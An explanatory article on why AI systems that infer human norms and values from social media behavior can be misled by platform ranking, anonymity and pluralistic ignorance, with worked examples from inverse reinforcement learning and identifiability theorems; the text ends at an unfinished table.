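# Inferring human norms from online behavior distorted by platform incentives

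## What it means to learn norms from online behavior

Learning norms from online behavior means inferring what a group does, what it approves of and what its members care about from traces such as posts, replies, likes, ratings and time spent on a page. This matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because a system that works among people has to know what they find acceptable, and nobody can write a complete list. But social media platforms shape the behavior they record. They reward some kinds of speech with attention, and they show some posts to millions of readers and others to almost nobody. The record can therefore be a poor guide to what the same people think or how they act elsewhere.

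Norms are hard to write down as a set of rules. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, give the example of a new staff member at a care home, who has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when they may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. No handbook covers this, so the newcomer learns by watching and by noticing who gets reprimanded, and a care robot would have to do the same. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that norms cover almost every kind of behavior, shift quickly and differ from group to group. People also often leave them unstated. Many norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, are arbitrary, so a system could not derive them from general principles about avoiding harm.

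Online records seem an obvious source of evidence about norms, because platforms already log what enormous numbers of people do and online communities reward and punish their members publicly. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, three coders took ten posts from each of five Reddit forums, choosing posts whose comments differed most in score (upvotes minus downvotes). They compared the high-scoring comments with the low-scoring ones and inferred the unwritten norms that would explain the difference. An AI system could do the same for millions of comments. Both approaches assume that a comment scored well because the community approves of comments like it, but an early comment may score well because more people saw it.

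Current AI systems struggle with this kind of learning even under clean conditions. Li and colleagues built a simulated community where a red X appears on anyone who breaks a hidden, arbitrary rule. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, the best of the seven language models they tested finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of test episodes. The models sometimes learned from their own penalties but made poor use of what happened to others. This is worrying because a system learning from platform records can only observe other people's behavior. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, models copied a group's meaningless habits along with its enforced rule, and kept doing so when it put them at a disadvantage. Both experiments tested models that had to learn a rule on the spot, so they are only weak evidence about systems that train on millions of records.

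### Norms, values and preferences

A norm can be descriptive or prescriptive. A descriptive norm is what most members of a group do, while a prescriptive norm, which psychologists usually call an "injunctive norm", is what most members think one ought or ought not to do. In a library, for example, most people speak quietly (descriptive) and most people think that one should (prescriptive). *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd et al., 2024) also uses the library example, but defines both kinds of norm as beliefs about what other people do or approve of. Such beliefs can be wrong, so it helps to distinguish them from what people actually do and think.

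Descriptive and injunctive norms often agree, and people readily infer that common behavior is approved of. Across six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman and colleagues told people that either 80% or 20% of others did a certain thing. Participants' ratings of how approved of and how moral the behavior was rose after they heard the high figure and fell after they heard the low one. A computer program that treats whatever is common as acceptable makes the same inference. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes norm-learning programs that avoid this by inferring descriptive norms from how agents behave and injunctive norms from what agents explicitly reinforce.

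Judging norms by how often people do something can suggest a norm where none exists or hide one that does. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that this habit does not depend on expecting others to do the same, whereas following a shared rule of fairness does. The same entry describes the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. Hungry hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though the hunters went out alone because of that norm.

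A value, by contrast, is something an individual person cares about, such as honesty or time with family. A reward function represents values mathematically by giving each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. Someone who says in a survey that they want to read long articles, and then watches short videos every evening, has a stated preference for the articles and a revealed preference for the videos.

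People can easily say things they don't mean, but the videos they watch can also be a poor guide to what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right, so the host can't tell what the guest wants just from how much the guest eats. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, contrast revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. They give the example that many users lament how heated online discussion has become but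 keep engaging with posts that provoke outrage.

### From actions back to values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard formal method for inferring values from behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behavior that scores well on it. In IRL, the AI system doing the inferring, called the learner, observes a person's actions and the options the person had, then looks for the reward function that would make those actions likely. To do this, it relies on a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's values turn into actions. Robotics researchers took up IRL because engineers often find it difficult to write down the correct reward function by hand, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*.

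The usual human model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. People mostly pick what they value more, sometimes pick what they value less, and make small mistakes more often than large ones:

$$P(\text{action}) = \frac{\exp(b \times \text{value of that action})}{\text{sum of } \exp(b \times \text{value}) \text{ over all the options}}$$

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so people often shorten the formula to "P(action) is proportional to exp(b × value)". The number b measures how consistently the person picks the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choice is completely random when b = 0, and the probability of taking the best option approaches one as b grows towards infinity.

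Suppose b = 1 and someone can answer a post with a civil reply, which they value at 1, or a mocking one, which they value at 0. The civil reply has weight exp(1) = 2.72 and the mocking one exp(0) = 1, so the chance of a civil reply is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. With b = 3 it would be 95%. The learner runs this calculation backwards. If it sees 73 civil replies out of 100 and assumes that b = 1, it infers that the person values a civil reply 1 point more than a mocking one. If it assumed b = 2, it would infer a difference of half a point from the same replies. This is a small example of the general results on what cannot be determined from behavior alone. In the full version by Jeon and colleagues, the learner starts with a probability for every candidate reward function and, after each new action, raises the probability of those that made the action likely.

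To use the formula, the learner must know which options the person had, because the sum in the denominator runs over them. Jeon and colleagues warn that when those options aren't directly observed, the learner may get them wrong and therefore misestimate the reward. This is a problem on platforms because someone who likes a post has chosen that over scrolling past, but could only like posts the feed showed them.

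The formula also treats mistakes as noise, which averages out. With enough replies, the learner's estimate settles on the right answer if the rest of the model is right. A systematic push in one direction does not average out. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, criticize the usual practice of fixing a single b because human judgments err systematically. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a perfectly noisy-rational person would need to know the exact value of every action, a requirement that ignores the ordinary limits of human thought.

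Adding likes to the reply example shows what a systematic push does. The writer still values civility at 1 and mockery at 0, but mocking replies draw likes, which are worth 2 points to the writer. Mockery is now worth 2 against civility's 1, so the writer mocks 73% of the time. A learner whose human model leaves out likes will conclude that this person prefers mockery for its own sake, and another million replies would only make it more certain. A mismatch between the assumed human model and how people really act is called misspecification, and most of the difficulties with online data are forms of it.

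### What the platform adds

Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or linger. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, which users see by default, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how the system builds this feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would react to each post, and the system ranks the posts by a single score, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes as a weighted sum of the predicted reactions. The system also filters out posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that look unsafe, and adds advertisements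 at the end. Other large platforms work broadly the same way, though Lazar and colleagues note that the score usually also draws on user surveys and on checks against the platform's policies. Experiments usually compare engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows.

A post's audience on a platform depends on the predicted reaction, and angry replies count as well as approving ones, so a large audience is not necessarily a sign of approval. People also show less restraint online than face to face, which is called online disinhibition. It appears in kind behavior, such as confiding in strangers, as well as in hostile behavior.

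### Where systems make the inference today

Feed ranking is the most familiar case. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that platforms infer what users want from what they do, which assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences. The resulting models of users' tastes determine what millions of people see others doing, and so influence what they consider normal, even if nobody intends the models as theories of norms.

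Language models infer norms less explicitly. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and in doing so learns a good deal about what people approve of. Nobody specifies a reward function or a human model at this stage. Developers who then treat the result as a picture of what people find acceptable are assuming that the people who wrote the text, and the way they wrote it, fairly represent everyone else.

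In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score that fits those picks, and developers then train the first model to earn high scores. The raters may be paid annotators or the product's own users. Horter and colleagues give the standard assumption about how raters choose, which is the same noisy rationality formula with two options. The chance that a rater prefers one answer depends on b times the difference between the two scores. If b = 1 and the difference is 1, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer, the same as for the civil reply.

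### From an attitude to a data point

In each of these cases, something a person thinks has to pass through several steps before it becomes data. For a post, the chain runs like this:

*a person holds a view → decides whether to post → shapes the post for an audience → the feed selects it → the learner sees it*

Most views are never posted. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. Expecting an audience affects both whether people post and how they word what they post. *Perceived social norms and how they relate to online media* (Panek, Mollen and Cascio, 2025) describes a study of features meant to increase engagement by making users more visible to mutual friends. The features may have reduced engagement instead, apparently because people wanted to avoid embarrassment. A learner that collects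 posts from a feed therefore gets the views of people who chose to post, worded for their audience, in proportions that the ranking system set.

Online posts can misrepresent a group's views even if everyone writes exactly what they think. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 100 hold a harsh view and 900 a mild one. Half of the harsh group and 5% of the mild group post, which makes 50 harsh posts and 45 mild ones. If the feed then shows each harsh post to twice as many readers as each mild one, 69% of what readers see is harsh, though only 10% of the group holds that view. Anyone who knew the two posting rates and the feed's preference could work back to the 10%, but the posts themselves don't contain those numbers. A learner can correct for a distortion only if it has a model of that distortion, and correcting for the feed alone would still leave the harsh view at 53%.

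## Choosing which norm to infer

In the earlier example of a group with a harsh minority, 69% of what readers saw was harsh, though only 10% of members held the harsh view. Calling the 69% distorted assumes that the goal was to learn what the whole group thinks. For someone who wants to know what a new reader will run into, 69% is the right answer. So before developers correct anything, they have to decide whether they want a descriptive or a prescriptive norm, whose norm it is, and what state those people are in (acting on impulse or after reflection, anonymously or in front of others).

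### One insult, several right answers

Suppose an anonymous forum has 1,000 members. In one month 100 of them argue with strangers in its threads, and 60 of those insult someone. The other 900 only read. Suppose also that private interviews, and a trial in which the same people argue under their real names, supply the rest of these invented figures:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do people who argue on the forum do? | Most insult a stranger (60 of 100) |
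| What do members in general do? | Most insult nobody (940 of 1,000) |
| What do the people who argue do under their own names? | Most stay civil (90 of 100) |
| Do those who insulted someone stand by it the next morning? | Most do not (40 of 60) |
| What do members think one ought to do? | Most think one should not insult strangers (850 of 1,000) |

If a learner inferred that "insulting strangers is normal here," that would be true of the people who argue but of nothing else in the table. The wider public, most of whom have never opened the forum, may have yet another view.

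The target also determines what counts as a distortion. A developer who wants to predict how the next argument on the forum will go should leave the effects of anonymity and anger in the data, because they will affect that argument too. For an assistant that drafts work emails, the developer needs to know how people behave under their own names, so anonymity is a distortion. For a tool that helps moderators, the developer needs to know what members think people should do, so the silence of the 900 readers is a problem as well.

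Even the descriptive question of how many people post insults depends on what counts as an insult. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 18 months of data on Reddit accounts, using software that estimates how many people out of ten would find a comment severely toxic. By its estimates, 3.1% of active accounts had posted a comment that at least nine in ten people would find severely toxic, and 33.1% had posted one that at least five in ten would.

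### What people do and what they approve of

People often do things that most of them disapprove of. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) either cleaned the floor of a hospital parking garage or covered it with litter, then put handbills under the cars' windshield wipers and watched whether returning drivers dropped them on the ground. In the littered garage 41% did, compared with 11% in the clean one. Among drivers who had just seen someone else drop a handbill, the figures were 54% in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one. Most Americans disapproved of littering, but an observer who had seen only the littered garage could easily have concluded that they didn't mind it. Cialdini and colleagues argue that a norm mainly affects behavior when something draws attention to it, and that seeing someone litter drew drivers' attention to what everyone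 else had done. An online thread already full of insults may affect commenters in the same way.

Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms suggests another reason why behavior can mislead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. Their own opinion of the norm is not a condition. The entry adds that beliefs about other people's opinions often affect behavior when personal opinions do not. A learner that observes compliance may therefore be learning what people think others expect of them.

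Those beliefs about others can be badly wrong. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject something that they think most others accept. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) describes research on college students, many of whom disliked heavy drinking but thought their dislike was unusual. They drank anyway to avoid losing touch with their friends. Someone watching the parties would see that heavy drinking was common but would wrongly conclude that students were happy with it. In a milder case from the Stanford entry, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

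Coggins and Steinert warn that a robot that learns by watching people follow an unpopular norm will adopt it and, by following it, give people more false evidence that the norm has support. Asking people instead may not help, because those who hide their dislike of the norm from friends may also hide it from whoever is training the robot.

There is some evidence of pluralistic ignorance about hostile content online. Participants in the surveys by Lee and colleagues guessed on average that 41% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, when the figure on the strict definition was 3.1%. They also underestimated how much the average American shared their wish for less harmful content, and learning the true figures reduced that error. However, the questions about wishes concerned which content should spread, and someone can want insults to spread less without thinking it wrong to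 insult a stranger.

A learner can't assume that people are more decent or more moderate than their peers think. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) compared actual with perceived opinion in 11 countries. In seven, people underestimated how many others thought climate change was mainly human-caused, by 12.3 percentage points in Brazil. In the other four they overestimated it, by 17.3 points in China. *The Illusion of Disapproval* (2026), discussing attitudes to tattooed teachers, explains that researchers can detect pluralistic ignorance only by measuring both what people privately think and what they believe others think. A log of posts and likes contains neither measurement.

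### Whether anonymity shows the "true self"

One view is that people who insult strangers anonymously, but not under their own names, show what they are really like when they are anonymous. *Disinhibition of negative true self for identity reconstructions in cyberspace* (Hu, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) starts from roughly this view. On this account, people hide undesirable traits and beliefs face to face to avoid disapproval, and anonymity lets them stop hiding. In terms of reward functions, someone may value mockery at 1 and civility at 0 but stay civil at the office because disapproval would subtract 3 from the reward for mockery. Anonymity removes that penalty, so their choice reveals their underlying values.

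Many people also feel more like themselves online. *Can You See the Real Me?* (Bargh, McKenna and Fitzsimons, 2002) reports that people who feel better able to express their true selves online are more likely to form close relationships with people they meet there. The paper also describes laboratory experiments that tested whether the self-expression was the cause.

In *The Online Disinhibition Effect* (2004), the psychologist John Suler disagrees with this conclusion because it treats personality as layers over a true core, when whatever holds a person back is just as much a part of that person. Someone who contains their aggression in person and vents it online has both tendencies, and each appears under different conditions. In Suler's account, going online shifts a person into a different cluster of feelings, memories and thoughts, with less guilt and anxiety. People probably don't have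 a single online self either, since email, chat and fantasy games bring out different sides of them. *The Online Disinhibition Effect, 20 Years Later* (Suler, 2016) compares the effect to alcohol, which may make one person sentimental and another angry without showing that either is what they "really" feel.

Suler's case rests on theory and observation rather than on a test, so it doesn't prove the true-self reading false. But it exposes a weakness in the calculation with mockery and disapproval, which assumes that anonymity removes a deterrent and changes nothing else. Three other explanations for online insults don't require a hidden wish to insult strangers. Suler notes that people who communicate by text can't see a frown or a shaken head, and they may insult someone because they don't notice the hurt. Suler also notes that some people treat online life as a game whose rules don't apply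 elsewhere, and they may insult someone because they think everyone is playing. AURA Lab's *Online Disinhibition Effect*, a university summary of the research, mentions a rival theory in which anonymity pushes people towards the norms of whatever group is on their mind, so an insult may be conformity.

There is also reason to distrust people's judgments about which behavior reflects someone's true self. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see a person's true self in behavior the observers consider morally good, and that the observers' own values affect the judgment. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* reports the same tendency even among people with a low opinion of humanity. Developers who tried to keep only the "authentic" part of an online record would therefore probably keep the behavior they approved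 of.

Throwing out everything people write anonymously would be just as much of a mistake. Suler calls the kind and confiding forms of the effect "benign disinhibition". For example, a man might tell his colleagues that he is fine but write on an anonymous patients' forum that he is terrified of his next round of treatment. The forum post is surely better evidence of how he feels, because he has a strong reason to hide his fear at work and little reason to invent it on the forum.

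People keep quiet about an illness largely to protect themselves from pity or stigma, so their silence is weak evidence of what they value. Insults are different because people hold them back partly out of concern for the other person's feelings, which is one of the values a learner is trying to find. A setting that weakens that concern gives worse evidence about those values.

Candor also has limits as evidence. Suler describes people who reveal a lot in a fast-moving email friendship and later regret it. The man's post is good evidence that he is afraid, but weak evidence that he thinks people ought to discuss their illnesses, or that he would want his own discussed. Not all talk of health depends on anonymity, either. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Posting Health-Related Content Among US Facebook Users* (2025), 69% of surveyed users had posted about health in the past year, though they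 posted general health information more often than news of their own or others' conditions.

### What should guide the system

Which state an AI system should serve is a question about values, so even complete knowledge of how people behave in every state would not answer it. Philosophers and AI researchers give at least three answers.

One option is to serve revealed preferences. The advantage is that no developer has to decide which wishes are respectable. But people can only reveal a preference between options they have. Lazar and colleagues point out that someone may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate but have no button to click that would express this. A forum member who would like threads without insults controls only their own replies, and may well insult others back once they have started. If everyone does this, the group appears in the log to have chosen hostility,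 even though every member would have preferred civility. A better model of individual mistakes would not fix this, because nobody could choose between a civil forum and a hostile one. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes, so someone who has known only hostile forums may stop hoping for anything else.

Considered preferences, the choices people would make under better conditions, are meant to solve this. Surveys can only partly measure them, and someone has to decide how much information and reflection is enough. Reflection doesn't always make people gentler. A member may conclude after a night's sleep that a stranger's racist remark deserved the insult it got. The deeper difficulty, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that people's values sometimes change without their learning anything. Their values may drift, or they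 may take up a new way of life or adapt to an addictive environment. The new values are no better informed than the old ones, so a system can't decide which to follow by asking what the person would want with more information.

Relying on what people would supposedly want on reflection, rather than what they do online, can also look paternalistic. Coggins and Steinert use the example of a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. Swearing harms nobody, they argue, so the designers should not impose their standard on the user. The same complaint applies to a developer who decides that people don't really want the crude jokes they keep choosing. The complaint is much weaker for insults, because the liberal principle behind it protects only choices that do not harm others. A learner that gives anonymous insults little weight as evidence of public approval also does not, by doing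 so, stop anyone from doing anything. The complaint becomes serious again when a system acts on the inferred norm, for instance by refusing to help a user write a rude reply.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favors a third answer: AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected negotiate and agree on. A moderation tool and a program for practicing heated debate could then treat the same insult differently. Behavior would still be evidence of what people value, but the goal would no longer be to satisfy the preferences behind it. The paper argues that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. For a moderation tool on the forum, the natural target would be what members, including the 900 who never post, calmly and privately think people should not write to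 a stranger.

People may not agree on a norm, or may agree on an unjust one. Coggins and Steinert note that a vote of 51% to 49% would give almost half of a robot's users a standard they reject, and that white Americans generally supported racial segregation for much of the country's history. Letting experts choose instead brings back the charge of paternalism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers several replies. Developers can give more say to the people whom a kind of abuse most affects. Each group can run its own system where that system barely affects outsiders. Minimum standards are also easier to agree on than a complete ranking of outcomes. These replies are reasonable, but the paper also suggests using standards that people *would* agree on if they negotiated. This helps less than it seems, because a system that learns from platforms would have to infer that hypothetical agreement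 from the same posts and likes.

Agreed standards can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each person's AI assistant keeps a running average of their past values and pulls them back towards it. In the model, a strong, fixed pull could keep people from adapting when conditions changed. The model assumes this influence, so it can't show how large the effect would be in practice, but it gives a reason to set a date for renegotiating any standard that a system follows.

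## What behavior alone cannot settle

Suppose the developers of the moderation tool want to learn what the forum's members think people should not write to a stranger. For evidence, they have the replies in the log. One user saw 10 hostile posts and 10 civil ones, and replied to 8 of the hostile posts and 2 of the civil ones. The developers want to know how this user feels about hostility.

Noisy rationality gives a quick estimate of how much the user likes each kind of post. For each post, the user can reply or scroll past. Let b = 1, give scrolling past a value of 0, and assume the value of replying is how much the user likes the post. By the formula, that value equals the log-odds of a reply, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of replying to the chance of not replying. This is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386 for hostile posts and ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386 for civil posts. The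 learner infers that the user likes hostile posts 2.77 points more than civil ones.

But perhaps this user replies in order to object. Under that human model, the more the user dislikes a post, the more likely a reply becomes. The same counts then give −1.386 for hostile posts and 1.386 for civil ones, so the user is now estimated to like hostile posts 2.77 points less than civil ones. Both human models predict replies to 80% of hostile posts and 20% of civil ones, so they fit the log equally well. Even with ten million posts in the same proportions, the learner could estimate the size of the difference very precisely but couldn't determine its sign.

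### Any values can fit any behavior

This is a small case of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is the human model, which maps a reward function to what the person would do in every situation. The learner sees this behavior, π, and looks for a pair such that p(R) = π. They assume the learner already knows π completely, and so can predict everything the person will ever do, to show that the difficulty doesn't come from scarce data.

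They prove in Theorem 1 that for any behavior π and any reward function R, some human model maps R to π. Let p be the human model that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, including the true reward function, its opposite, and one that rewards only the number of commas in a post. This p is absurd as psychology because it describes someone who would act the same way no matter what they valued, but no observation of the person's behavior could rule it out.

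The second half of the theorem is that any human model that could produce π does so for some reward function. The learner therefore can't use the behavior to find the right human model first and then use that model to infer the values.

IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward value, or adding 5 to all of them, is harmless because it leaves the best behavior unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear once the learner has watched an optimal person in enough different environments, but the one in Theorem 1 may remain however many environments the learner sees. An AI system can't avoid the risk by choosing a compromise, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, which shows that whatever the system does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the largest shortfall possible for any system under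 any reward function.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point in terms of error rates. A person could leave exactly the same archive of behavior in two possible worlds but want different things done in each. In the reply example, one user wants to see more hostile posts and the other wants fewer. A procedure that uses only the archive has the same chance of choosing "more" in both worlds, and the same chance of choosing "fewer". Those two chances add up to at most one, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure is right no more than half the time. The result holds only if nothing else separates the two worlds. The paper lists three things that could: reliable statements from the person, experiments that change the person's situation, or good reasons to think one of the worlds is impossible.

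### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A learner could do the same and discard the person who would act identically whatever they valued. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They find that some useless pairs are among the simplest that fit. In one, a person values nothing and has the behavior π built in. In another, a person values only doing exactly what π prescribes, and does it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. These two pairs add only a few lines to that program.

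The sign-flipped pair is more worrying. For any human model p, let −p be the model that behaves under a reward function R as p would under −R. Then −p with −R gives the same behavior as p with R, because the two minus signs cancel. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the flipped pair is about as simple as the original. If the original describes someone competently pursuing what they value, the flipped pair explains the same behavior as competent pursuit of what they hate. An AI system that adopted the flipped reward function would work towards the worst outcome for that person.

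In the reply example, the flipped human model −p describes an ordinary person who argues with posts they dislike. A developer might want to ban −p because it looks so perverse in the abstract, but a ban on perverse human models wouldn't exclude it here.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair people would consider *reasonable* is more complex than the useless ones. A reasonable pair has to specify which parts of someone's behavior are mistakes, and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human values and biases would have to include many such facts. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and sometimes with themselves.

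One objection to this part of the argument is that even a very complicated reasonable pair may be the shortest way to generate the behavior, if the behavior does come from values combined with biases. Another is that the argument may prove too much. One could similarly "explain" the universe with an initial state that lists everything that will ever happen and laws that do nothing, yet physicists have still found real laws. These objections give some reason to reject the useless pairs, but they don't rule out the flipped pair, which is more dangerous for a system meant to learn what people approve of.

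### Assumptions about values

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the human model that can't be deduced from observations. Examples include "people seldom work against their own goals" and "people reply to posts they like." The theorem also applies to human beings, so they must rely on such assumptions too, yet they often agree about what a friend wants and where the friend is being foolish.

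Their poker example shows how much the inferred reward depends on these assumptions. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same move. Seeing how Alice reached her decision would help, but only if the observer could tell which of her thoughts were about cards and which were about Bob.

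On a platform, the text of Alice's replies is the most direct evidence available of what she thinks. "This is vile" and "exactly right" suggest opposite attitudes to a post. To learn from replies, the learner has to assume that people mean what they write, which is usually reasonable but fails for sarcasm and for people playing to an audience. This is still a much better assumption than that every reply signals approval.

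Asking people directly also requires assumptions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that one could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons. Whoever picks the questions needs some theory of what values are like, and the paper recommends stating that theory openly. Sometimes there may be no preference to find. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses cases where a person cannot rank the options. The person still picks one, and the log records the pick the same way as a firm preference.

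*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that people's values are connected as means and ends, so a learner that knows some of them can infer others. Someone who wants the forum to keep its newcomers, and who sees that insults drive newcomers away, has a reason to dislike insults even if they have never replied to one. Using these connections could greatly reduce the data the learner needs, but they can't show on their own whether the person is for or against something. If the learner reversed every value, so that the person wanted newcomers to leave and therefore welcomed insults, the means would still fit the ends. The learner needs to get the direction of at least one value from another source, and can then infer others from it.

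### How wrong a human model may be

Developers need to assume some model of human behavior, and any model they choose will be wrong in places. How much this matters depends on whether a slightly wrong model leads them to infer slightly wrong values or very wrong ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds that both can happen.

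The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the error in a human model. It is the average, over the actions a person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's true probability and the probability the model assigns to it. It is zero when the model is perfect.

Theorem 2 of Hong and colleagues covers actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observations and any assumed human model, there is a possible true human whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose values are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error exceeds half of the largest error possible. They construct this human by changing the behavior only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. In their illustration, a person with one kind of values is a billion times more inclined than the model assumes to choose actions in a tiny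 interval around the single observed action. The interval is so narrow that the change hardly affects the model's overall accuracy, but it contains all the evidence the learner has. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias would have to fall exactly on the observed actions.

The good news is Theorem 3:

$$\text{average squared error in the inferred values} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the human model}$$

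Halving the error in the human model halves this limit on the error in the values. The theorem requires strong log-concavity. This means that if the logarithm of any action's probability is plotted against how much the person values something, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with c measuring the minimum sharpness of the bend. The curve therefore can't fall and then rise again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla: making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla.

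Their experimental results are consistent with the theorem. In the first set, a simulated person crossed an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal worth 3 points, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1 point, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too much about the near future, while the learner assumed they had neither bias. In the second set, the learner had to infer where a spacecraft's pilot was trying to land. Ten real people played a version of this game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players, then moved the learner's human model step by step from near-perfect piloting towards that imitation. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the model matched the players better, and no small error in the model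 produced a disastrous error in the inferred site.

These results are encouraging for robotics, but they do not address the problem of the minus sign. Hong and colleagues assume that perfect knowledge of the human model would be enough to identify one reward function. In the grid experiments, the learner could also assign the goal only values between 1 and 4, so it could not have inferred that the person wanted to avoid the goal.

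### Replies to what people love and what they hate

Hong and colleagues do not discuss social media, but their log-concavity condition fails if people reply most to posts they love or hate and scroll past the rest, which is plausible. Suppose a user's liking for a post is scored from −2 (hates it) to 2 (loves it), and the user replies to 80% of posts at −2, 27% at 0 and 79% at 2. The chance of a reply falls and then rises as liking increases, which log-concavity rules out. To satisfy the condition, the user would have to reply to at least 79% of the posts they don't care about. Hong and colleagues give a navigation puzzle with the same V shape as an example of their assumption failing, and they warn that anyone who relies on the bound in such a case could get catastrophically bad results without noticing.

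A small error in the human model can reverse the inferred value. Suppose the learner has the V shape right but swaps its two ends, so it predicts replies to 79% of the most hated posts and 80% of the most loved. This user hates hostile posts and replies to 80% of them. The value that best fits that rate is 2, so the learner infers that the user loves hostile posts. The human model is off by one percentage point (a KL divergence of about 0.0003), but the inferred value is off by the entire length of the scale. Ten posts would be too few to distinguish 79% from 80%, but with ten million the learner would be certain of the wrong value. In Theorem 2 an adversary chooses where to place the small error, whereas here it arises from an everyday habit.

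Going back to plain noisy rationality doesn't solve this. With b = 1, it predicts that the user will reply to only 12% of the posts they hate most, when the true figure is 80%. A model error that large leaves no guarantee of accurate values. Reliable evidence of the sign from another source would help. If the learner knew that this user disliked hostile posts, it could ignore the right-hand half of the V. The remaining half slopes only one way, so it can satisfy log-concavity, and better modeling would again improve the estimates. The calculation doesn't show whether users of a platform such as X really reply in this pattern, so developers should test that experimentally before they trust the bound.

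### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which kinds of error are harmless, even to a learner with unlimited data. The weaker of its two standards requires the inferred reward function to yield the same best course of action as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank every possible course of action in the same order. The paper applies both standards to the three most common human models. One of them, maximum causal entropy, describes someone who pursues reward while keeping their choices as random as possible.

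| Assumed human model | Harmless errors if only the best course matters | Harmless errors if the full ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
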